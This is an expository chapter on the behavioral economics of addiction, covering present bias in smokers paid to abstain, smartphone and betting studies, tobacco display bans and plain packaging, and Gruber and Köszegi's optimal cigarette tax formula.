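Suppose that a day without cigarettes always brings a smoker 12 units of later benefit, while the immediate discomfort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 units. A time-consistent smoker abstains whenever the discomfort is below 12, which is on 60 percent of days. A present-biased smoker with a β of 0.7 abstains only when it is below 8.4, which is on 42 percent of days. If this smoker expects to have a β of 0.85, they predict abstaining on 51 percent of days. The 9-point gap between their predicted and actual abstinence is a sign of naivety.

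Researchers can't tell from predictions alone how much present bias a person expects. A sophisticated smoker and a consistent one who sees less benefit in quitting could both correctly predict a 42 percent chance of abstaining. Researchers therefore also ask about a payment for abstaining on some future day. A payment worth 2 units would raise each of these smokers' chances of abstaining by 10 percentage points.

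For a consistent smoker, the extra abstinence comes on days when the discomfort is slightly greater than the benefit, by 1 unit on average. Half of the payment on those days only makes up for the loss. The payment is therefore worth 2 units times the average of the predicted chances of abstaining with and without it. Smokers who expect to be present-biased value it above this benchmark, as Carrera and colleagues' gym members did with payments for exercise. The difference is their premium:

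| Smoker | Predicted abstinence, unpaid | Actual abstinence, unpaid | Benchmark value | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 60% | 60% | 1.30 | 0 |
| β = 0.7, fully naive | 60% | 42% | 1.30 | 0 |
| β = 0.7, expects 0.85 | 51% | 42% | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.7, sophisticated | 42% | 42% | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The partially naive smoker's premium of 0.18 for a 10-point increase in abstinence equals 1.8 units per extra day of abstinence. This smoker therefore expects to ignore 15 percent of the 12-unit benefit when the day comes, so their expected β is 0.85.

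### Smokers who were paid to abstain

Chaloupka and colleagues used this approach with 397 American smokers over 12 weeks in 2017. The smokers chose, for example, between $50 for not smoking in a particular future week and $10 whether or not they smoked. Payments for abstaining ranged from $10 to $400. Participants reported each week whether they had smoked, and some had to photograph themselves taking a saliva test.

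The earlier estimate that these smokers were overconfident by nearly 40 percentage points comes from their valuations. It is too high, because every valuation concerned a week with a payment, while many of the weeks in which the researchers observed smoking had none. The estimated gap for a week without a payment was 29 points. Even this overstates misprediction, because the valuations include a premium for self-control as well as the money people expected to earn.

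Chaloupka and colleagues used a model to estimate smokers' present bias separately from the present bias they expected to have. The average β was 0.67, and the average expected β was 0.85. In the model, a week without smoking causes 8.88 units of discomfort and brings 8.78 units of later benefit. A β of 0.67 reduces the benefit to 5.88 and implies a 5 percent chance of abstaining. The β that smokers expected would reduce it only to 7.47 and imply a 20 percent chance, so by this measure they overestimated their chance of abstaining by 15 percentage points. With no present bias, the chance would be 48 percent.

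The evidence for present bias is stronger than the evidence that smokers were partly aware of it. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.54 to 0.73 for β and 0.64 to 1.01 for the expected β. The second interval just includes 1, which would mean full naivety, although Chaloupka and colleagues report a test that rejects full naivety.

Participants were also asked to choose between $80 now and $100 in a month, and between $80 in six months and $100 in seven. Their answers had no detectable relation to the β estimated from decisions about smoking. This supports O'Donoghue and Rabin's warning against measuring present bias with choices about money.

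### A program whose benefits smokers missed

In the second month, Chaloupka and colleagues offered a random two-thirds of the smokers either $20 or $100 for each week of abstinence, with a lottery deciding the amount, and referred them to online help with quitting. In the third month, after the weekly payments had ended, the program raised this group's abstinence rate by 5.8 percentage points relative to the other smokers.

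In the model, this was worth 0.56 units a week. Judging by their valuations, the smokers expected a benefit of only 0.13 units before the program, and afterwards thought it had made abstaining harder by 0.08 units. The estimates are imprecise. The error before the program could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the error afterwards is less likely to be (p = 0.04).

Projection bias can explain the first error, but if it were the whole explanation, the smokers' beliefs should have improved once they had felt the change. Some may have been in withdrawal when the program ended and expected to feel that way for another month. Chaloupka and colleagues point out that this explanation requires at least two changing states, a short-lived craving and a more lasting habit, which makes it harder to decide which state's preferences should count.

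### How smoking comes to cost $414 a week

The study is often cited for its estimate that smoking costs smokers about $400 a week in well-being. The figure depends on how one values the smoker's choices:

| Preferences used to judge a week of smoking | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Present-biased, still addicted | +$2,726 |
| Long-run, still addicted | +$91 |
| Long-run, with the habit weakened by the program | −$414 |

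Removing present bias eliminates almost all of the apparent gain from smoking. The gain becomes a loss only after adding the program's benefit, which Chaloupka and colleagues value at $505 a week. The third row, which they describe as the preferences of an unaddicted person, reflects only the average effect of a month-long program in which most participants kept smoking, so they think $414 is probably too low.

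The estimate could also be much too high, because it is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). Smokers responded so weakly to payments that the model can't reliably convert well-being into dollars. In the model, offering $400 to a smoker with an even chance of abstaining raises that chance to only 61 percent. The confidence interval for the conversion rate includes zero.

### Time on the phone

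People misjudged themselves much less in a similar experiment on smartphones. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; journal version 2022) studied 1,933 American adults in spring and summer 2020. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

A quarter of the participants, chosen at random, received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day compared with people without the bonus. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the bonus ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit.

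The participants had learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, but before then they reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day. That is 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Even this small response may not have been foresight, because it came mostly in the first half of the waiting period, whereas a response due to foresight should have been strongest just before the bonus began.

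Yet the participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the bonus ended. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people knew about the habit but largely ignored it when deciding how much to use their phones. They call this projection bias, although in Loewenstein and colleagues' original version the person's forecasts are wrong too. A person can therefore make a correct forecast without acting on it.

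To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues gave another randomly chosen group an optional tool for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. In the final three weeks of the study, 78 percent of the group still had limits that would have restricted their original use. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and people would give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. Participants with neither the tool nor the bonus underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, so they seem to have been only slightly naive.

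Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that people saved with the tool because, in their model, using the apps less today also weakens the desire to use them later. They assume that the tool removes self-control problems completely, so the estimate would be higher if it removes only some of them. People spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, so the 31 percent doesn't measure how much less they would use their phones overall without self-control problems.

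Individuals also differ widely from this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They put the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than the estimate for smokers. They caution that short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and may have changed how addictive these apps are.

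### Building a good habit

People seem to have acted on their knowledge of habit in an experiment on handwashing, which is a beneficial addiction in Becker and Murphy's sense. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) gave households in rural India soap dispensers with sensors that recorded when people used them. Hussam explains in *Getting into the habit* that some households also received reports on their handwashing, and others received reports and tickets they could exchange for goods. Both treatments increased handwashing, and the effects lasted well after the treatments ended.

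To test for foresight, Hussam and colleagues told some households in advance that their handwashing would be monitored. These households washed their hands more before the monitoring began, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts. But the announcement may have reminded people to wash their hands, and present-biased people could also have responded this way.

### Bettors who expect to break even

In a newer experiment, false beliefs about money mattered far more than self-control. In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) used betting account records to study 444 Americans who bet heavily on sports. The typical participant had been betting about $153 a week.

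Brown and colleagues asked what participants would pay for a "Bet Less Bonus", which rewarded them with about 2 cents for each dollar by which they reduced their betting over 30 days. Participants valued it at an average of $17.58. Given their predictions, it would have been worth $15.72 if they had expected no self-control problems. They therefore valued the bonus at an extra $1.86 for an expected reduction of $274 in bets, or about 0.7 cents per dollar. Participants slightly overestimated how much they would bet, so Brown and colleagues found no sign of naivety about self-control.

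Participants expected to break even but lost an average of 7.5 cents per dollar bet. This error was about ten times as large as the measured self-control problem. Because participants thought betting cost them nothing on average, their behavior doesn't show that they enjoyed even their last dollar of betting enough to accept a 7.5-cent loss. An observer who assumed correct beliefs and consistent choice would infer that they did.

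Participants did not overestimate their past winnings, so bad memory doesn't explain their optimism. Showing them their actual records also did not make them less optimistic about future bets. Brown and colleagues suggest that bettors may attribute their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill.

The study may understate both problems among frequent bettors in general. Its participants were 96 percent male and unusually well educated, and they showed fewer signs of problem gambling than a national sample of weekly sports bettors. The model treats each month separately, so it does not measure whether betting is habit-forming.

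Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata find in *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets* that bettors in Brazil also overestimate their returns. Bettors expected to get back about 1.75 reais for each real they bet, compared with a regulatory benchmark of 0.85. Information about returns lowered these expectations by 28 to 37 percent, but reduced the share of a windfall they allocated to betting by only 2.1 percentage points. Correcting a false belief may therefore change behavior much less than the size of the error suggests. Because the study did not measure self-control, it can't show whether temptation accounts for the rest of the betting.

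### Different mistakes with the same measurements

These experiments detect a gap between what people want in advance and what they do, but several mechanisms can produce it. Chaloupka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generally distinguish false beliefs about future discomfort from false beliefs about future present bias. They assume that smokers know how much discomfort to expect, and attribute the error to false beliefs about present bias.

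In the example at the start of this section, a fully naive smoker, who misjudges their own impatience, predicts abstaining on 60 percent of days, abstains on 42 percent and has no premium. A consistent smoker would have the same results if they valued the later benefit at 8.4 and misjudged the craving, wrongly believing that the discomfort would never exceed 14.

Cue-triggered mistakes are at least as hard to separate from present bias. Suppose a smoker has no present bias but enters a hot mode on a random 30 percent of days and always smokes on those days. On the other days, they abstain whenever the discomfort is below 12, so they abstain on 0.7 × 60 = 42 percent of all days, the same as the smoker with a β of 0.7. If they think hot modes occur on only 15 percent of days, they predict they will abstain on 51 percent, the same as the partially naive smoker.

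The payment distinguishes these two smokers only if it can't influence the hot mode, in which case the cue-triggered smoker has no premium. But suppose this smoker expects the payment to cut the chance of a hot mode from 15 to 10 percent, perhaps by serving as a reminder. Their premium is then 0.21 units for a 12-point increase in abstinence, or 1.75 units per extra day. A researcher who assumed present bias would estimate an expected β of 0.85, the same as for the partially naive smoker.

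Allcott and colleagues' results raise the same problem. Their model represents self-control problems as an extra pull toward the phone in the moment, and they note that it makes much the same predictions as present bias. A notification that sets off unwanted use could also create such a pull. Brown and colleagues likewise say they did not design their experiment to identify the mechanism behind bettors' self-control problems.

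The difference affects the size of the harm, even when behavior is identical. The present-biased smoker in the example fails to abstain only on days when the discomfort is between 8.4 and 12, when abstaining would have brought a small net gain. By their long-run preferences, they lose an average of 0.32 units a day. The cue-triggered smoker also fails on easy days, when abstaining would have been well worthwhile, and loses an average of 1.08 units a day, more than three times as much.

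Daily records of discomfort and cues could help distinguish these smokers. The present-biased one would always abstain when discomfort was low, while the cue-triggered one would still smoke on 30 percent of such days. Chaloupka and colleagues instead recorded whether people had smoked at any time during a week, which combines days of low and high discomfort.

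## Hiding cigarettes and removing branding

It is hard to separate present bias from cue-triggered mistakes using payments and predictions, but some governments have changed the cues. A *display ban* requires shops to keep tobacco out of customers' sight. *Plain packaging* replaces a brand's colors and logos with a standard drab pack that shows the brand name in a standard font. If prices stay the same, the models of addiction predict different responses to these policies.

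### What each model predicts

In Becker and Murphy's model, someone who plans to buy a pack will ask for it even if it is hidden. Hiding packs matters only if it makes cigarettes harder to find, leaves smokers knowing less about them, or makes smoking less enjoyable. Removing branding could well make smoking less enjoyable, and *Plain packaging of cigarettes and smoking behavior* cites studies in which plain packs made the taste and quality of the cigarettes less appealing. A smoker with time-consistent preferences who enjoyed the brand would then smoke a little less and be worse off.

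Present bias alone adds little to the case for hiding packs, unless seeing one makes abstaining harder. The smoker in the earlier example, with a β of 0.7, counted the later benefit of abstaining as 8.4 units, too little to outweigh 10 units of discomfort. If hiding packs cut the discomfort to 8, this smoker would abstain. A consistent smoker counts the full benefit of 12 units, so would abstain either way.

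In Bernheim and Rangel's model, fewer cues mean fewer hot modes, which mainly helps people who are trying to abstain, but total use may not fall. In the earlier four-state example, suppose a ban halves the chance of a hot mode in every case. The person in state 1 still uses on purpose. In states 2 and 3, the chance of use falls from 20 to 10 percent. In state 4, the person no longer thinks a clinic is worthwhile and goes out instead, with a 40 percent chance of use.

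In the long run, this person still uses in about half of all periods, because they return to state 1 sooner and use deliberately there. But the share of use that goes against their wishes falls from 24 to 12 percent, and the value of state 1 rises from 100 to about 110. The ban could also encourage someone to start. Before the ban, for the person who had never used the drug, trying it was worth 112 and never starting was worth 120. With fewer cues, trying it is worth about 121. In this model, consumption figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a ban has helped people.

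Displays and branded packs are also advertisements. They can make smoking look normal and attractive to people who have never smoked, for whom a pack is not yet a cue that recalls past use.

| Explanation | Smokers who don't want to quit | Smokers trying to quit | People who have never smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent plan | little change, unless they enjoy the brand less | little change | little change, unless they learn less about cigarettes |
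| Present bias | little change | fewer lapses, if seeing packs makes abstaining harder | little change |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | little change | fewer lapses | no fall in uptake |
| Cues that change tastes | somewhat less smoking | fewer lapses | no direct effect |
| Lost advertising | gradual decline | gradual decline | less uptake |

### Impulse purchases

Experiments show that visible packs increase craving. *Point-of-sale cigarette marketing and smoking-induced deprivation in smokers* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which 1,216 smokers and recent quitters visited a virtual shop. Those who saw an enclosed display reported less craving than those who saw an open one.

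Other researchers use full-size replica shops. *How does removing menthol tobacco product displays at point-of-sale affect adolescents’ cigarette smoking intentions?* describes the RAND StoreLab in Pittsburgh, which stocks more than 650 items and has a wall of tobacco behind the checkout. According to *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment, Geolocation Tracking, and Neuroimaging*, a 2026 study protocol, experiments in virtual and replica shops have found that removing or hiding tobacco marketing reduces urges to smoke and attempts to buy. The protocol also notes that causal evidence from everyday life is lacking.

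*The effect of retail cigarette pack displays on unplanned purchases* (2009) reports interviews with 206 daily smokers outside shops with open displays, where they had just bought cigarettes. The purchase was unplanned for 22 percent of them. Displays influenced 47 percent of the unplanned purchases and 12 percent of the planned ones, so about a tenth of all purchases were both unplanned and influenced by a display. Hiding the packs would probably reduce smoking by less than a tenth, since some of the smokers who made those purchases would have bought a pack soon anyway.

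Impulse buying seems to be less common under display bans. *Impact of Point-of-Sale Tobacco Display Bans* (Li, Borland and colleagues, 2013) compared smokers in four countries and found fewer impulse purchases in places with bans. In Canada, the share of smokers who noticed displays fell from 74.1 percent in 2006 to 6.1 percent in 2010, while exposure to tobacco marketing in shops stayed high in the United States and the United Kingdom.

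Smokers who have recently tried to quit report more impulse buying than other smokers. Poole, van den Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Is Seeing Cigarettes in the Retail Environment Associated With Impulse Purchases?*, surveyed 1,223 Dutch smokers in 2022, after the Netherlands banned displays everywhere except in specialist tobacco shops. Of those who had tried to quit in the past year, 47.4 percent said they sometimes bought cigarettes on impulse, compared with 24.3 percent of other smokers. Impulse buyers were also more likely to report seeing packs at the checkout or seeing a relative buy cigarettes.

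These answers fit both the cue-triggered model and naive present bias. Someone who is trying to quit doesn't plan to buy cigarettes, so almost any pack they buy is an impulse purchase, including one bought by a naive present-biased smoker who abandons a resolution at the checkout. Smokers with strong cravings may also be more likely to notice packs.

*The Association of Exposure to Point-of-Sale Tobacco Marketing with Quit Attempt and Quit Success* describes an Australian study in which Germain and colleagues surveyed 222 smokers and contacted them again 18 months later. Smokers who were less sensitive to displays were no more likely to have tried to quit, but they were more likely to have succeeded. We would expect this if displays trigger lapses. But the measure of sensitivity included unplanned purchases, so it may partly reflect poor self-control in general.

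### Adult smoking after display bans

England banned tobacco displays in large shops in April 2012 and in small ones three years later. Kuipers, Beard and colleagues studied the first stage in *Impact on smoking of England's 2012 partial tobacco point of sale display ban* (2016), using monthly surveys covering 129,957 adults from January 2009 to February 2015. Smoking did not drop significantly when the ban began, but its decline then steepened by 0.46 percent a month. By the end of the study, smoking was about a seventh less common than the earlier trend implied.

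This would be a very large effect for a rule that left packs on show in small shops, so other changes probably contributed. E-cigarette use was growing rapidly, although Kuipers and colleagues adjusted for it. Cigarette prices rose so steadily that the researchers could not separate the effect of price from the passage of time. The study also had no comparison group without a ban.

Among people who still smoked, the number of cigarettes per day kept falling at its previous rate. This fits the cue-triggered model. If hidden packs prevent a few relapses each month, the number of smokers will shrink slowly, while those who don't want to quit will smoke as much as they would have anyway. But the loss of advertising could have the same effect by gradually making smoking seem less normal. The survey did not follow individuals over time, so it can't show whether would-be quitters relapsed less often.

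Kuipers and colleagues report that studies in Ireland found no significant short-term change in adult smoking and no noticeable fall in tobacco sales in the first year of a display ban.

A comparison of 77 countries gives a more favorable result. He, Shang and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on the Effect of Point-of-Sale Display Bans on Smoking Prevalence*, found that bans reduced daily smoking by about 7 percent between 2007 and 2014 (6 percent for men and 9 percent for women). The analysis controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. But governments often introduce several tobacco measures together, and *Impact of Point-of-Sale Tobacco Display Bans in Thailand* notes that the effect of a display ban alone is hard to isolate.

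Bans on advertising in shops show a similar pattern. *Association Between Point-of-Sale Advertising Bans and Cigarette Smoking* (Cheng, Shang and colleagues, 2018) found that annual consumption fell by 128 to 154 cigarettes per person in countries with these bans, relative to countries without them, or a little over a third of a cigarette a day. The estimates account for cigarette prices and other tobacco policies. This result makes it more plausible that display bans work by removing advertising, though advertisements may also act as cues.

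### Young people who have never smoked

If a display ban discourages people who have never smoked, it can't be doing so by preventing cue-triggered relapses. Ford, MacKintosh and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a ban on the open display of tobacco products*, surveyed British 11- to 16-year-olds before, during and after the introduction of the ban. They counted a young person as susceptible unless the person firmly ruled out smoking in the next year, at age 18 and if a friend offered a cigarette. Among the 2,953 who had never smoked, the results were:

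| | 2011: no ban | 2014: large shops only | 2016: all shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed packs on display in the past month | 81% | 66% | 28% |
| Susceptible to smoking | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| Average number of brands recalled | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Susceptibility to smoking fell as displays disappeared, but the timing doesn't match well. Susceptibility first fell by 5 percentage points while the share who noticed displays fell by 15 points. It then fell by another 5 points while that share fell by 38. If removing displays were the main cause, the second fall in susceptibility should have been larger than the first. A general decline in the appeal of smoking could explain both falls, and plain packs were also starting to replace branded ones by the time of the last survey.

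England's partial ban on tobacco displays may have hidden too little to have an effect. *Cohort study investigating the effects of first stage of the English tobacco…* (Bogdanovica, McNeill and Britton, 2017) followed 1,035 pupils at seven schools in Nottinghamshire and found that the share who regularly noticed tobacco displays in supermarkets changed little after the ban.

International comparisons are more encouraging. Ford and colleagues cite a study of six European countries in which display bans were associated with 15 percent lower odds of regular smoking among adolescents. *Global Evidence on the Association between POS Advertising Bans and Youth Smoking Participation* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that bans on advertising in shops were associated with 25 to 30 percent lower odds of youth smoking, depending on the measure. Only one of the three results was significant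 at the usual 5 percent level.

### Plain packs in Australia and elsewhere

Australia became the first country to require plain packs in December 2012. The government's official review of the policy, *Tobacco Plain Packaging PIR* (2016), included an analysis by the economist Tasneem Chipty. The data were individual survey responses from January 2001 to September 2015 (Chipty 2016, *Addendum to Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure*). Chipty estimated that the new packs reduced the smoking rate by 0.55 percentage points relative to the historical trend, or about one person in 180.

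The estimate covers both the removal of branding and larger graphic health warnings, because Australia introduced them at the same time and Chipty could not separate their effects. A consistent smoker could respond to the warnings by learning about the risks, and a smoker prone to hot modes could respond to them as reminders.

The result may also depend on the choice of trend. *Plain packs review finally published* (Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, 2016) objects that smoking changed little in the first years of the data and fell steadily from about 2006, so a straight line through the whole period understates the later decline. Suppose, for example, that the smoking rate stays at 24 percent for five years and then falls by 0.6 points a year. A line fitted to the first 12 years predicts 19.5 percent in year 14, but the true figure is 18.6. A policy introduced after year 12 would seem to have reduced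 smoking by 0.9 points even if it had no effect.

Other Australian figures don't clearly show a faster decline. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Post-implementation evidence from…*, a page that supports plain packaging, daily smoking among adults fell from 15.9 percent in 2010 to 13.3 percent in 2013, 12.8 percent in 2016 and 11.6 percent in 2019. Most of the fall between 2010 and 2013, the largest of the three, probably came before plain packs. Sinclair Davidson, a critic of the policy, told Canadian legislators in testimony on openparliament.ca that the fall from 2013 to 2016 was not statistically significant. Davidson also pointed to a 25 percent increase in tobacco excise and to rules that already hid packs in shops.

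Manufacturers can also make the effect of plain packs harder to measure by changing their prices. A company that can no longer compete on brand image may cut prices, which would hide a real effect of the packs. It may instead raise prices for its remaining loyal customers, and smoking would then fall because of the higher prices rather than the packs' appearance.

*Plain packaging on tobacco products in France* quotes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses health research, as concluding that plain packs "may reduce smoking prevalence". At the time, the only evidence from a national policy came from Australia. *Just how plain are plain tobacco packs* reports that Japan Tobacco International had earlier complained that a review for the British government did not estimate the size of the effect. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it was right that studies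 of how packs look to smokers can't measure how much people smoke.

Research in countries that adopted plain packs later shows clear changes in smokers' attitudes. In France, which introduced them in January 2017, the share of smokers embarrassed to show their pack doubled from 5.9 to 11.9 percent. In England, the share who did not like the look of their pack at all rose from 16 percent in 2016 to 53 percent in 2018, according to Tobacco in Australia's *Real world research on the effects of plain packaging*. But the packs regained some of their appeal within two years, perhaps because smokers got used to them or companies changed their products. Denmark introduced plain packs and a display ban through the same law, so their effects there will be hard to separate.

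### Current rules

In its 2025 report, the World Health Organization counted 25 countries that had adopted plain packaging, according to PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*. The Canadian Cancer Society later counted 27 countries and territories, up from nine in 2018, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Canadian Study Says Graphic Labels Growing*.

The United Kingdom already requires plain packs for cigarettes and rolling tobacco. It also requires at least 20 cigarettes per pack, which prevents the sale of smaller packs that some smokers might use to limit their smoking. The *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it bans the sale of tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. It also lets ministers restrict displays of tobacco, vapes, nicotine products and cigarette papers. These powers took full effect in England and Wales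 on October 29, 2026.

In July, the UK government's *Tobacco and vapes* (2026) proposed extending plain packaging to all tobacco products and cigarette papers, and setting new limits on the packaging and display of vapes. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on new restrictions aimed at reducing youth vaping* (2026) adds that ministers were considering ending the display exemptions for duty-free shops and bulk tobacconists. The consultation closed on October 2.

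### Mistakes, tastes or lost advertising

The most direct evidence that packs cause mistakes comes from the laboratory. Hogarth, Maynard and Munafò (2014), in *Plain cigarette packs do not exert Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control*, taught smokers that one key earned points toward cigarettes and another toward chocolate. The smokers then chose between the keys while a screen showed a branded pack, a plain pack or no pack. In two experiments with 23 and 121 smokers, they chose the cigarette key 62 percent of the time with a branded pack, 53 percent with a plain pack and 52 percent with no pack.

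Hogarth and colleagues argue that cues can prompt people to seek tobacco regardless of how much they currently value smoking. In earlier experiments, the effect of smoking cues was no weaker when people had just smoked, received nicotine replacement or seen health warnings. This pattern is consistent with cues leading people to make mistakes, but it could also arise if cues changed people's tastes by adding a fixed amount to the pleasure of smoking.

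Even if the cue's effect is a mistake, it doesn't look like the strict hot mode. Hogarth and colleagues think a smoking cue makes people expect that pressing the tobacco key is more likely to be rewarded. In a related experiment, telling participants that the cues did not signal this removed the effect. A branded pack also raised the choice of tobacco by only about ten percentage points, and the smokers were not choosing between smoking and a plan to quit.

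Plain packs may also become cues as smokers get used to them. In the second experiment, participants who had smoked from plain packs beforehand responded no differently from the others, but they had used the packs for only one day.

The fall in impulse buying under display bans is therefore reasonable evidence that cues affect buying, but not that they do so by causing mistakes. Cues could instead change people's tastes. The distinction may not matter much for display bans, because people like the smoker in the bar can gain from avoiding a cue either way.

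The distinction matters more for plain packaging. If branding only triggers unwanted smoking, removing it helps the smokers who then lapse less often and leaves the others no worse off. If smokers enjoy the branding, those who continue lose some of that enjoyment, and a fall in smoking does not by itself show that smokers are better off. If the main effect is that fewer young people start, the case for these policies depends on whether advertising would have informed their choices or distorted them, which cannot be settled with any of the models of addiction.

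## Optimal taxes and the choice of welfare standard

Taxing cigarettes reduces smoking in Becker and Murphy's model and in the present-biased one, so a fall in smoking can't show whether a tax is too high. That depends on how much of the harm smokers already take into account, and on whose judgment of the harm should count.

### Harm to others

A time-consistent smoker already takes into account all the later harm to themselves, so the best tax equals the externality, which is the harm to others. A higher tax would stop such smokers from smoking some cigarettes that are worth more to them than the pre-tax price plus the harm to themselves and others.

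The usual estimates of this tax are low. Gruber and Koszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, cite an estimate by Manning and colleagues of 16 cents a pack in 1986 and an update by the Congressional Research Service of 37 cents. The average American excise tax was already 76 cents. The estimates are low partly because smokers die early and so collect less from Medicare and Social Security, even though they add to health costs that other people share.

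Second-hand smoke might add as much as 70 cents a pack to the externality, and low birth weight 42 to 72 cents. With the highest estimates, the externality comes to $1.79. But most of the additional harm falls on the smoker's own family, and the Cato Institute's *Smoking internalities* notes that many economists expect smokers to take it into account themselves. That seems optimistic if smokers are present-biased, since someone who gives too little weight to later damage to their own lungs may well do the same with later damage to a child's.

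### Harm that smokers undercount

Gruber and Köszegi derive an additional tax for sophisticated present-biased smokers. A simplified derivation starts from the condition for such a smoker given earlier. Suppose that smoking is steady, that each unit of stock does the same harm h in every period, and that everything is in dollars. Write x for δ(1 − d). The total later harm from one cigarette is then:

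H = xh + x²h + x³h + … = xh / (1 − x)

Judged by long-run preferences, people should smoke until the benefit of the last cigarette, minus its price before tax, equals H. But a sophisticated smoker stops when the benefit net of price and tax, n, satisfies n = x[n + βh + (1 − β)λn]. Solving for n gives:

n = βxh / [1 − x(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

The tax has to make up the difference between H and n. Rearranging H − n gives Gruber and Köszegi's formula:

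t = [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − δ(1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)] × (1 − β) × H

If past smoking had no effect on present smoking (λ = 0), the fraction would equal 1 and the tax would be (1 − β)H, the part of the harm that the smoker ignores. With a habit, the tax is lower because sophisticated smokers already smoke less to restrain their later selves. The formula also assumes that the government returns the revenue to consumers in payments that don't depend on how much they smoke.

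To estimate H, Gruber and Köszegi count only the years of life that smokers lose. They value a worker's life at $6.4 million, which makes an extra year at the end of a smoker's life worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years earlier than nonsmokers on average, so they lose about $605,000, or $30.45 per pack. The per-pack figure is roughly 100 times the usual estimate of the harm to others. It may be too high, because smokers and nonsmokers differ in other ways that affect how long they live, but it also leaves out all the illness that smokers suffer before they die.

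With monthly periods and β = 0.9, δ = 1, d = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, δ(1 − d) is 0.4. The numerator is 1 − 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.32, and the denominator is 1 − 0.4 × 1.07 = 0.572. The tax is therefore (0.32/0.572) × 0.1 × $30.45 = $1.70 a pack, on top of any tax for harm to others.

The optimal tax is sensitive to how strong the habit is (λ) and how quickly the stock fades (d). Over the values that Gruber and Köszegi try, it ranges from 33 cents to $2.89. They rule out the lowest figure because it requires a d of 0.5 and a λ of 0.9, which imply that smoking would keep falling long after a tax increase. The fall between months 7 and 13 would be about 74 percent as large as the fall between months 1 and 7, but in their data it was only about 13 percent as large. They conclude that the tax should be at least about a dollar.

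The choice of β matters even more. Gruber and Köszegi picked 0.9 to represent a modest self-control problem, but a β of 0.7 would raise the $1.70 figure to $5.67.

Naive smokers need a higher tax because they see no reason to restrain their later selves. Under the same simplifying assumptions, a β of 0.9 gives the full (1 − β)H, or about $3.05. Gruber and Köszegi don't calculate a figure for naive smokers, but they expect it to be much higher if people seriously underestimate their self-control problem. The best tax for naive smokers may be high enough to eliminate harmful smoking, because it has to correct their false forecast as well as their present bias, whereas the best tax for sophisticated smokers always leaves some.

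Sophisticated smokers could in principle buy restraint privately, which would leave less for a tax to correct. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the market can supply it. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote. A contract not to smoke is also hard to enforce, because smoking is difficult to prove in court.

### Taxes or licenses

A tax also falls on consistent smokers, who have no internality to correct. If the tax is small, they lose little, because the cigarettes they give up were barely worth their price. Present-biased smokers benefit from smoking less, because the cigarettes they give up were leaving them worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, find that simple taxes can generally raise total welfare if the government returns the proceeds to consumers.

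They also find that "sin licenses", which require people to decide in advance how much they will consume, sometimes work better than taxes. Suppose the smokers in the first section must get a free license today if they want to smoke tomorrow. The consistent smoker who values the later benefit of abstaining at 9 gets one, since abstaining is worth −1. The smoker with a β of 0.7 does not, because abstaining tomorrow is worth +1.4 when judged today. When tomorrow comes, though, smoking looks better to this present-biased smoker by 1.6 units. A tax large enough to outweigh that would also stop the consistent smoker, who prefers smoking by only 1.

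The license works even for naive smokers, who don't get one because they expect to abstain. But it would fail if unlicensed smokers could easily buy cigarettes from license holders, and it would frustrate people who can't predict which days will be stressful.

### Taxing compulsive use

In the strict version of Bernheim and Rangel's model, a tax discourages drug use only in the cold mode, when people's choices need no correction. People in the hot mode use the drug regardless of the tax.

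The earlier four-state example shows the difference between raising a drug's price and making it scarce. Suppose that, for one period, the government taxes each use by 2 units and divides the revenue equally among people in the same state. Alternatively, suppose that for one period half of all attempts to get the drug fail. The effects on use and well-being are:

| State | Chance of use without either policy | With the tax | Gain from the tax | With scarcity | Gain from scarcity |
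|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | −0.9 | 50% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 10% | +1.7 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 10% | +3.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 40% | +5.2 |

The tax greatly reduces use in state 1, where use was deliberate and worthwhile, and has no effect on use in the other states. Scarcity also hurts the person in state 1, but it prevents half the lapses in states 2 and 3. In state 4, scarcity makes going out safe enough that the person skips the clinic, so use rises even though the person is better off.

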